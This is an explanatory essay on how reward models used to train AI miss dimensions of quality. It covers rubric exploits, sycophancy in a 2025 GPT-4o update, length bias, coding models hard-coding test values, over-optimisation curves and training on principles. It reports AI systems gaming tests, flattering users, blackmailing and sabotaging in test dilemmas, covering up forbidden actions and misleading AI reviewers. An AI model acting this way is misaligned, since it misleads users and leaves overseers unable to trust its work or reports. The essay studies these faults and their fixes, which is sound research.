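Designers often add rewards for progress deliberately, because a system learns faster from frequent rewards than from a rare one. The mistake can also arise when the reward is learned from people's choices. Usually, people compare short stretches of behaviour, and the reward model is fitted as if they judged only what happens within each stretch. If they also consider what is likely to follow, they will prefer a stretch that ends close to the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons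 of single steps, the learned reward can then measure future prospects instead of present value. In the three-state example, an agent trained on this reward stays in the state that is only a means to the goal.

The theorems about harm apply only to this example, but Marklund and colleagues identify two features of it that they expect to cause trouble elsewhere. The agent can rarely reach the most rewarding states, and it can easily return to states that are promising but have little value in themselves. They cite the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

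Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often begins by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for longer periods. A reward model trained on therapists' choices might reward each short success. Because a cured patient stops coming and the rewards end, the system could get the most reward by asking for one minute again and again. A provider who noticed this could correct the reward, but the researchers warn that the system might then repeat some other step short of a cure.

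## What happens when reward models miss a dimension

In the theorems, a reward either includes an attribute or leaves it out. A real reward model takes the whole answer as input, so whether it misses a dimension depends on how its score changes as that dimension varies. The score can go wrong in three ways.

The score may barely respond to the missed dimension. Some developers grade answers with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each request, and use a language model to check which criteria an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 12,956 such criteria by type. About 90 per cent of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9 per cent went to whether the answer's statements were true or it avoided something undesirable. Adding one required fact and two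 false statements to an answer could therefore raise its score.

The score may also respond in the wrong direction. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) added an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure", before correct answers. Five reward models' accuracy in choosing the correct answer over a wrong one then fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. Training on these scores would discourage a language model from admitting doubt.

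Finally, the score may depend on too little information. A database program can pass separate tests of three commands and still fail when a user combines them, and the test results won't show this fault. Similarly, a reward model that can't look up an answer's sources lacks the information to detect some errors.

### Approval and accuracy

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

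OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training combined several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

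Adding a new signal can make a wrong answer score higher overall than an accurate one, even if the old signal remains. Suppose an agreeable but wrong answer scores 2 points less than an accurate one on the primary signal and 3 points more on user approval. If approval has half the weight of the primary signal, the wrong answer loses by 0.5. If the two have equal weight, it wins by 1, even though the primary signal still penalizes it.

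The episode is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs data.

The checks before release didn't stop the update. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so it shared a weakness with the reward it was supposed to check.

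Under Austin's definition of the customer, it is hard to say that the work got worse if users are the only judges of an answer's worth and they liked the new model. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback, and a user may enjoy an answer today but regret following it next month. By that later judgement, or by OpenAI's own, the update was worse than no update, which would make it a case of dysfunction.

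Fein and colleagues tested for a similar fault under controlled conditions. They took questions for which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. Depending on the reward model, an answer agreeing with the user's mistake scored highest between 24 and 63 per cent of the time.

Sycophancy is hard to remove because agreeing with the user is often right. One reward model favoured agreement in 99.6 per cent of cases when the user was correct and 58 per cent when the user was wrong. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove agreement's influence from the reward models' internal calculations, they could not reduce harmful agreement without losing some helpful agreement or causing other problems. Wang and Huang similarly attribute sycophancy to a reward that gives users' satisfaction too much weight relative to accuracy.

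### Length, style and substance

Longer answers are often more complete, so a reward model can learn to favour length itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes similar preferences for lists where prose would suit better, and for broad statements that touch on many points without answering the question. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks, bold text and exclamation marks to these preferences. People don't always share them, and *BiasReducer* (2026) includes a test built from real comparisons in which people preferred the shorter or less heavily formatted answer.

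However, we can no longer assume that reward models favour long answers. Fein and colleagues collected three answers to each problem in a set of school mathematics problems: a wrong answer, a correct one of about the same length, and a wordier version of the correct one. The wordier version averaged 477 words, and the shorter correct answer averaged 171. If length didn't affect the scores, both correct answers would outscore the wrong one equally often.

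An older reward model chose the correct answer much more often when it was wordy, while several newer ones chose it less often when it was wordy. The newer models' developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. These models still missed the dimension that mattered, correctness, because they sometimes gave more weight to brevity.

These experiments test reward models, not the language models that developers train with them. They show which answers the reward models' scores would encourage, but a language model may not learn to exploit every weakness in them.

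### Passing tests without doing the task

Developers often train coding models without a learned reward model, by running the code the models write. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how to build such a task from a fix that programmers made to a real project. The developer undoes the fix, asks the model to solve the problem, and then runs the tests that came with the original fix. The reward depends on whether the tests pass.

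Such tests can fail a correct program because they require details that weren't in the instructions. They can also pass an incorrect program, either because they don't check for a particular fault or because the model wrote code designed to pass them. For example, if the only test of an addition function checks 3 + 4, a function that always returns 7 will pass.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures how much visible tests miss. It contains 30 programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. Models can use one set of tests while they work, and a second set stays hidden. In the database task, the visible tests check commands individually, while the hidden ones can combine them. Every model could pass the visible tests on every task, but the gap between visible and hidden results grew with task complexity.

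*SpecBench* treats this gap as a measure of reward hacking, getting a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. That measure is too broad if the term implies cheating, because a programmer who works honestly from the visible tests can also overlook how two features interact. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a stricter definition, counting a solution as a hack if the code copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed values that pass them but would not work elsewhere. It calculates the hacking rate only among solutions that pass the visible tests, since otherwise a model that failed everything would look honest.

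Both kinds of failure matter to someone who needs working software, but a developer should respond to each differently. A model that overlooks interactions may need more training, while one that copies expected values has learned to exploit the tests.

Cheating also varies a great deal between models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight coding models on twenty tasks, three times each, and recorded attempts to cheat the tests. More models tended to try cheating on tasks at the edge of what they could solve, and none tried it on two of the tasks. This makes sense if a shortcut is worth taking only when the honest solution is difficult. The study also found that recent Claude models, used as a baseline, no longer showed the cheating that users had reported in earlier ones. A gap in a test therefore makes cheating possible, but it doesn't determine whether a model will cheat.

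### The over-optimisation curve

These examples don't show how the value of a model's work changes as training on a faulty reward continues. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in a simulation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons labelled by the large one and used the smaller models' scores as the proxy reward.

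They optimised the proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, the usual training procedure. The other was best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. As they optimised harder, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd).

Here d is the distance between the new behaviour and the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. For reinforcement learning, βd becomes β log d.

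The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.25, to show the shape of the curve.

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The whole gain disappears at twice the peak distance under the best-of-n formula, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, then used it to successfully predict results with up to 60,000.

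Larger proxy models lost less of the gain, and more comparisons also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model reached its peak at almost the same distance as a smaller one.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Yang, Guo and colleagues found it with rubrics in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). They trained a model on medical questions, using a weaker AI judge for the reward, and periodically had a stronger judge grade answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising, to 72 per cent. In a similar experiment on science questions, the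 stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, revised the picture by asking how much the data allows. They proved that, in a simplified model, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Optimising harder raises this limit only until K reaches about log M. After that, only more comparisons can raise it, and they do so slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise a limit proportional to √log M by only about 40 per cent.

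Aouad and colleagues then tested the formula over that range in a simulation like the one from 2022. The formula fitted the peak gold scores closely, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy model.

A fall from the peak is over-optimisation, but it isn't necessarily dysfunction. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a small chat model on rubric scores. Its win rate on difficult chat requests rose from 61.8 per cent before training to a peak of 70.8 per cent, and averaged 67.4 per cent over the last third of training. The developer should have stopped earlier, but the model was still better than it would have been without the reward.

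### Is this Austin's curve?

The over-optimisation curve follows the same pattern as Austin's interviewer example. As the bonus rose, the value of the interviewer's work first increased and then fell, while the number of interviews kept rising.

But Austin's curve shows the effect of raising the bonus, with the interviewer settling on one division of effort at each bonus level. Gao and colleagues kept the reward fixed and varied how hard they optimised it. Their setup is closer to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a system keeps optimising an unchanging proxy. Gao and colleagues note that this model produces very similar curves to theirs.

 

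The reasons for the fall may differ as well. In Austin's model the measure stays accurate, and value falls because the interviewer neglects something it doesn't cover. The proxies in the 2022 simulation were trained on a gold model's judgments of whole answers, and nobody had set them up to ignore any quality. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from outputs unlike the proxies' training examples. For instance, a reward model trained on examples in which longer answers were always better may go on rewarding length in answers far longer than any of those examples.

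Random error alone would not explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, then the gold score would still rise with the proxy, on average by half as much.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank when researchers repeatedly retrained the reward model, though the gains began to level off after three rounds. This is some evidence that unfamiliar outputs contribute to the problem. In the 2024 study of direct training, correcting for length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so a preference for long answers can't be the only cause.

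The two explanations overlap, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. A reward model may fail to respond to a quality because that quality hardly varied in its training examples. Training against the reward model then produces answers in which the quality varies a lot, and the omission starts to matter.

Mahmoud and colleagues came closer to separating the causes. They trained a model on rubrics with either a weak or a strong AI checker, then asked three other AI models to compare its answers with the untrained model's, without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, overall quality fell by 2.26 points on medical questions with the weak checker and by 0.95 with the strong one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 with the weak checker and 0.31 with the strong one. Better checking prevented more than half the loss in medicine and about four fifths of it in science.

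What remained is at most the effect of gaps in the rubric, since the strong checker also made mistakes. In the medical experiment with the strong checker, the individual qualities changed as follows:

| Quality of the answers | Change on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|
| completeness | +1.07 |
| factual correctness | −0.85 |
| relevance | −1.10 |
| conciseness | −2.91 |

This looks a lot like partial supervision. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so they became more complete but worse in the other three respects. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of requests, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent. By the second group's standard, training left the model worse than it started, which is dysfunction and not just a fall from a peak. But all the judges were AI models, and patients or doctors might weigh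 completeness differently.

Even a quality in the rubric can suffer if it has little weight. Xia and colleagues found that scores on conciseness criteria fell steadily while the total rubric score rose. The model was listing irrelevant or redundant material, which helped it meet other criteria.

### Adding or removing one reward

To test Austin's claim directly, researchers could train copies of one model with rewards for none, some and all of the critical dimensions, then have people judge the results. Nobody appears to have run this experiment in full, but several studies have added or removed one reward and recorded the effect on other qualities.

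Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) provide the closest test in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They used a reward model to train a small language model with no penalty, a moderate penalty or a strong penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answers. They repeated the training four times at each setting. The penalty in effect added brevity to the rewarded dimensions.

| Outcome | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
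|---|---|---|
| average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Neither sycophancy nor accuracy on multiple-choice questions changed significantly, but stated confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at the untrained model's level, so the penalty caused the change.

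For someone asking factual questions, this is dysfunction, because few people would accept a drop of 15 percentage points in the chance of a correct answer in exchange for answers a sixth shorter. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty redirected training towards sounding confident, since leaving out expressions of doubt shortens an answer and reward models tend to favour confidence. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out the facts. The results don't show how much each effect contributed.

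The same researchers reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models or in training on preferences. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving the problem elsewhere. In this experiment, a developer who corrected for length and then checked only length would have missed the loss of accuracy.

Other studies remove a reward instead. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) trained a model to use software tools with a five-part reward, then retrained it without each part in turn. Without the reward for giving tools the right inputs, results fell by 4.2 points on one benchmark but improved on another, apparently because the model called tools more aggressively. In *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026), removing the reward for carrying out each part of a research plan substantially reduced the number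 of key points covered. Both results fit the idea that qualities suffer when training stops rewarding them, although benchmark scores often mix several qualities.

Removing a reward does not always do visible harm. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a research system trained partly on a reward for citations. Halfway through, the researchers split the training into two runs and switched off the citation reward in one. That run finished with an average score of 61.2 across four benchmarks, compared with 60.6 for the other. The model may have learned to cite well by then, or the remaining rewards may have been enough to keep its citations good. An average of overall scores could also hide somewhat worse citations.

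## Would full coverage, or less reward, work better for AI?

A developer who suspects that a reward misses something can reward more qualities, rely less on the reward, or train the model to value the right things. These options correspond roughly to Austin's full supervision, no supervision and delegation, respectively.

### Rubrics as full supervision

A rubric is an attempt to cover everything that matters in an answer. In the version that Mahmoud and colleagues describe, each criterion has a weight, and the reward is

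(weight of desirable features present + weight of undesirable features absent) / total weight.

Suppose the rubric for a question about a medicine has three criteria. Naming the main side effect is worth 5 points, saying when to see a doctor is worth 3, and avoiding a wrong dose is worth 2. An answer that names the side effect and gets the dose right, but never mentions a doctor, scores 7 out of 10. An answer that names the side effect and says when to see a doctor, but gives a wrong dose, scores 8. Training on this rubric would favour the dangerous answer, even though the rubric covers the dose. Paying an interviewer for every activity at the wrong rates has the same fault.

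The usual reward in mathematics is a check that the final answer is correct. The 2025 paper *Rubrics as Rewards* treats this check as a rubric with one criterion. Adding criteria lets developers train models on questions that have no single right answer.

Some gains carry over to tests outside training. Mahmoud and colleagues tested models on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. A model trained with a strong checker scored 0.316 and was still improving when training ended. With a weak checker, the score peaked at 0.293 and then lost a quarter of its gain. However, HealthBench also gives 76 per cent of its weight to things an answer should contain, so it is slanted in much the same way as the training rubrics.

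The weak checker disagreed with a panel of three stronger models on about 17 per cent of medical criteria, and the strong checker on about 8 per cent. Training made the weak checker's errors matter more. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which answers had newly gained credit. The share of this credit that the whole panel rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weak checker, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the strong one.

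The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The checkers accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, counted things that an answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. Both checkers made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weak one made about seven times as many. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied such faults by planting known biases in a checker, so that they could see when a model began to exploit them.

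Fuller coverage is also expensive. The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed had about 26 criteria per request. At that rate, their 12,519 medical training requests would need about 325,000 criteria, far too many for doctors to write by hand, so developers have language models generate them. One call to the checker can grade a whole rubric, which limits the cost of extra criteria. But the strong checker cost substantially more to run than the weak one, which Mahmoud and colleagues give as one reason weak checkers remain common. Developers therefore still have to weigh the benefit of better measurement against its cost, as in Austin's model.

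Adding criteria can't achieve full coverage, because a developer can list the facts an answer should include but not every way it might mislead, ramble or go off topic. A broad criterion, such as "contains no false statements", would cover countless errors, but only if the checker could recognise them.

Two recent methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This resembles the random pay formulas of Ederer and colleagues, but those work because a cautious employee spreads effort to guard against an unfavorable formula. Training usually rewards a high average score, and if the criteria have equal weights, the average score on a random selection equals the score on the full rubric. Any benefit must come from something else, perhaps from preventing the model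 from learning to rely on one weakness. Dropping criteria also can't add missing ones. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses that problem more directly by repairing faulty rubrics before training starts.

### Combining several rewards

Developers can also combine rubrics with rewards that a program can verify. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study that used verifiable rewards for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The combination worked better than either reward alone. Wider coverage helped, as Austin's claim would suggest, but the two rewards applied to different questions, so the study doesn't show what happens when the same answer gets several scores.

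In that case, the developer has to decide how to trade one score off against another. Suppose answer A scores 0.7 for accuracy and 0.5 for completeness, while answer B scores 0.3 and 1. Averaging the scores gives A 0.6 and B 0.65, so B ranks higher despite being less accurate. Multiplying them gives A 0.35 and B 0.3, so A ranks higher.

Multiplying the scores is closer to Austin's idea of a critical dimension, because an answer that scores zero on either quality gets no reward. But it also makes a checker's mistakes more harmful, since one wrong zero removes the whole reward for a good answer. And if every answer scores zero on one quality, all the rewards are zero, so training can't favor the answers that are better on the other.

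### Machine-checked proof

Formal mathematics comes closest to full coverage. A mathematician can write a theorem and its proof in a precise language, and a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step against the rules of logic. A developer can choose to reward a model only when the program accepts its proof, so the model gets no reward for a fluent but mistaken argument, half a proof, or a proof of a similar theorem.

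The developer still has to close a few loopholes. For example, Lean lets users mark an unfinished step with the word "sorry" and add their own assumptions, so the developer has to withhold the reward from proofs that rely on either.

It is harder to make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem someone wanted to prove. Suppose a translator means to write "every even number greater than 2" but writes "every even prime number greater than 2". No such number exists, so any claim about all of them is trivially true, and a model could earn the full reward for proving it.

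A correct proof can also be hard to read, because it may run to thousands of lines without showing which idea makes it work. Whether readability is a critical dimension depends on the customer. An engineer who needs to know that a circuit design meets its specification may never read the proof, but a mathematician who hopes to use the idea elsewhere may get almost nothing from a proof that nobody can follow. For the mathematician, rewarding accepted proofs is still partial supervision. A developer could add a reward for short proofs, but a proof may be short only because an automatic procedure handles the difficult steps.

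Even then, the measured quality is the hardest to add afterwards. People can rewrite a correct but unreadable proof, perhaps with a model's help, and check the new version too, but they can't fix a false medical answer if they don't know it is false.

### Training less

When an employment office stops counting interviews, its interviewers still know how to do the job. Almost any sensible reward would improve a language model trained without rewards or demonstrations, because such a model only continues text. If someone asks it for the capital of France, it may produce more quiz questions.

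It is fairer to compare a model trained on a reward with the same model just before that training. Mahmoud and colleagues started from a model that already answered questions, so their results show that adding a faulty reward can make a usable model worse. They don't show that developers should do without rewards altogether.

A developer can also keep the reward but limit how far training follows it. One common method subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Training then maximises

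average reward − β × KL divergence,

where the KL divergence measures the drift and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best solution, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(score/β).

Suppose the starting model gives an accurate answer 80 per cent of the time and an answer with an invented source the other 20 per cent. The reward model mistakenly scores the answer with the invented source 1 point higher. The table shows how often the model would invent a source after training.

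| Strength of penalty, β | Answers with an invented source |
|---|---|
| no training on the reward | 20% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.25 | 93% |

A stronger penalty limits the harm, but the trained model still invents sources more often than the starting model. The penalty also limits improvements. If the reward model correctly favoured the accurate answer by 1 point, training with a β of 4 would raise that answer's share only from 80 to 84 per cent. Setting β is much like choosing the size of a bonus, and the best value depends on how much the developer trusts the measure.

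Early stopping also limits drift, by ending training before the reward has had its full effect. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, a penalty that held the model closer to its starting point worked much like early stopping. It did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from that point.

It is hard to know when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak checker, the training score kept rising almost to the end, long after the panel's score had peaked. They found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities moved closer together while training was still improving the model, and in every run they were closest within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

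But the panel used the same rubric. Going by the warning sign, training with the strong checker should have continued to the end, even though judges without a rubric preferred the starting model. The sign can be used to detect that a checker has stopped being useful, but not that the rubric leaves something out.

### Training on principles and reasons

The nearest equivalent to delegatory management is to teach a model what its developer values and why, then rely on its judgement. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced a list of standalone principles with a long document explaining how it wants its Claude models to behave and why.

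*Claude’s Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), compares this with trusting experienced professionals to use their judgement instead of following a checklist. It also argues that narrow rules can teach the wrong lesson. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of people's needs. Anthropic keeps firm rules for a few very dangerous actions, such as helping with a bioweapons attack, where predictability matters more than flexibility.

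Anthropic also has Claude use the document to write training examples and rank possible responses, and developers can turn such rankings into a reward. This isn't pure delegation, because the principles influence what Anthropic measures as well as what it hopes Claude will value.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested whether reasons add anything to examples of good behaviour. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained copies of the model further, each on different data, and measured how often each copy misbehaved.

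| Further training | Amount of text, in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| examples of behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| similar examples, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| a larger set of examples with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the first two sets of examples, the AI always avoids the bad action, so explaining the choice seems to account for much of the difference. The advice is even stronger evidence, because it worked with far less text and was not much like the tests. Its quality mattered a lot, since misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent when Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely.

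They also tried selecting examples with the reward model Anthropic was using at the time, but this worked even worse than the plain examples in the table. They think the reward model's scores were a poor guide to good behaviour in such dilemmas. So when a reward misses a dimension, teaching reasons may achieve something that more training on the reward would not.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefits of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. However, that later training used tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so it rewarded behaviour that agreed with the principles. A harder test would reward the model for something that conflicts with its principles. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim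 that their methods would prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging experiment. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well and another on the same number about AIs that chose badly. Both copies then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. The two mostly scored about the same on more realistic conversations, and their average scores did not differ significantly when they carried out tasks on their own.

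These results don't directly contradict those of Kutasov and colleagues, because OpenAI used fictional scenarios instead of a statement of principles and deliberately left out safety training. But the results show that the influence of such documents can fade in situations unlike the ones the documents describe.

Anthropic's later experience is a similar reason for caution. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. By then, Anthropic had been using the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* for several generations of models. Models seem to learn more from reasons than from examples alone, but there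 is little evidence that reasons can make up for a bad reward.

### How models differ from employees

Austin treats an employee's motives as given. If the employment office offers the interviewer a bonus of 3/2 and later withdraws it, the interviewer goes back from (8, 2) to (4, 4), unless the bonus has displaced some internal motivation. Training, however, changes the AI model. A model that has learned to favour a measured quality will go on favouring it after release, when nobody is scoring its answers. This lasting distortion strengthens Austin's warning about partial measures.

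The same power lets a developer instil better motives, which an employer can do only slowly, if at all. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models given identical training on how to behave can adopt different values if they first train on different documents about their intended values. The effect of a reward may therefore depend on what a model has already learned, and nobody can predict the harm just from what the measure misses. For now, though, developers can be more confident that the distortion will last than that good values will carry over to new situations.

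Unlike a worker, a model also doesn't tire. If it holds no effort back, as Wang and Huang assume, a reward can only redirect its effort. That would strengthen the case against partial measures.

But training can make a model more skilled as well as change its priorities. An interviewer with eight units of effort and a bonus of 3/2 splits them (6.4, 1.6), and the work is worth 6.4 instead of 8. If the bonus also made the interviewer 25 per cent better at both activities, the work would be worth 8 again, and any larger improvement would leave the customer better off. This is a strong objection, because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has made models much better at mathematics and coding. The gain in skill from a partial reward can outweigh the distortion even when there is no spare effort to bring out.

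Austin's case for leaving people unsupervised also depends on them leaning towards the best mix of effort. An AI model's first tendencies come from text that people wrote for many purposes. Kutasov and colleagues think this explains much of the blackmail. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered tool use, so when using tools the model probably relied on what it had learned from earlier text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In a version of the sabotage test, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

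This weakens the case for using no reward. If an agent starts at (7, 1), its work is worth 5.3. Rewarding only the neglected activity could move the agent to (4, 4), where the work is worth 8. A partial reward that corrects a known weakness can therefore improve the mix. Still, the judges preferred Mahmoud and colleagues' starting model, which suggests that a model's dispositions may be quite good by the time a developer considers a later round of training. In that case, leaving the model alone is a serious option.

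Finally, developers can test a change in reward at little expense by training copies of one model on different rewards and comparing the results. An employer can't have the same person work the same year twice, once with a bonus and once without.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, went further and let AI systems run the experiments. Each system proposed a fix for one fault, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, checked the results and tried again. According to Anthropic, the systems closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score for deception and a perfect one, while human researchers, who had at most eight hours each, closed 20 per cent. The systems found fixes for all ten faults in the study, and the best fixes also worked on tests the systems had not used in their search.

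This weakens Austin's explanation of why harmful measures last, at least for a developer who makes an honest mistake and wants to correct it. But the study chose faults that already had public benchmarks, and tests often miss the same quality that the reward leaves out. AI systems can be used to look for unknown faults, but they can be misled. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems whose reports convinced AI reviewers that they had achieved something when they had not, sometimes even when the reviewers had instructions to look for that kind of cheating. An easy test also helps only if someone thinks to run it, and OpenAI had no such test for sycophancy when it released its GPT-4o update.
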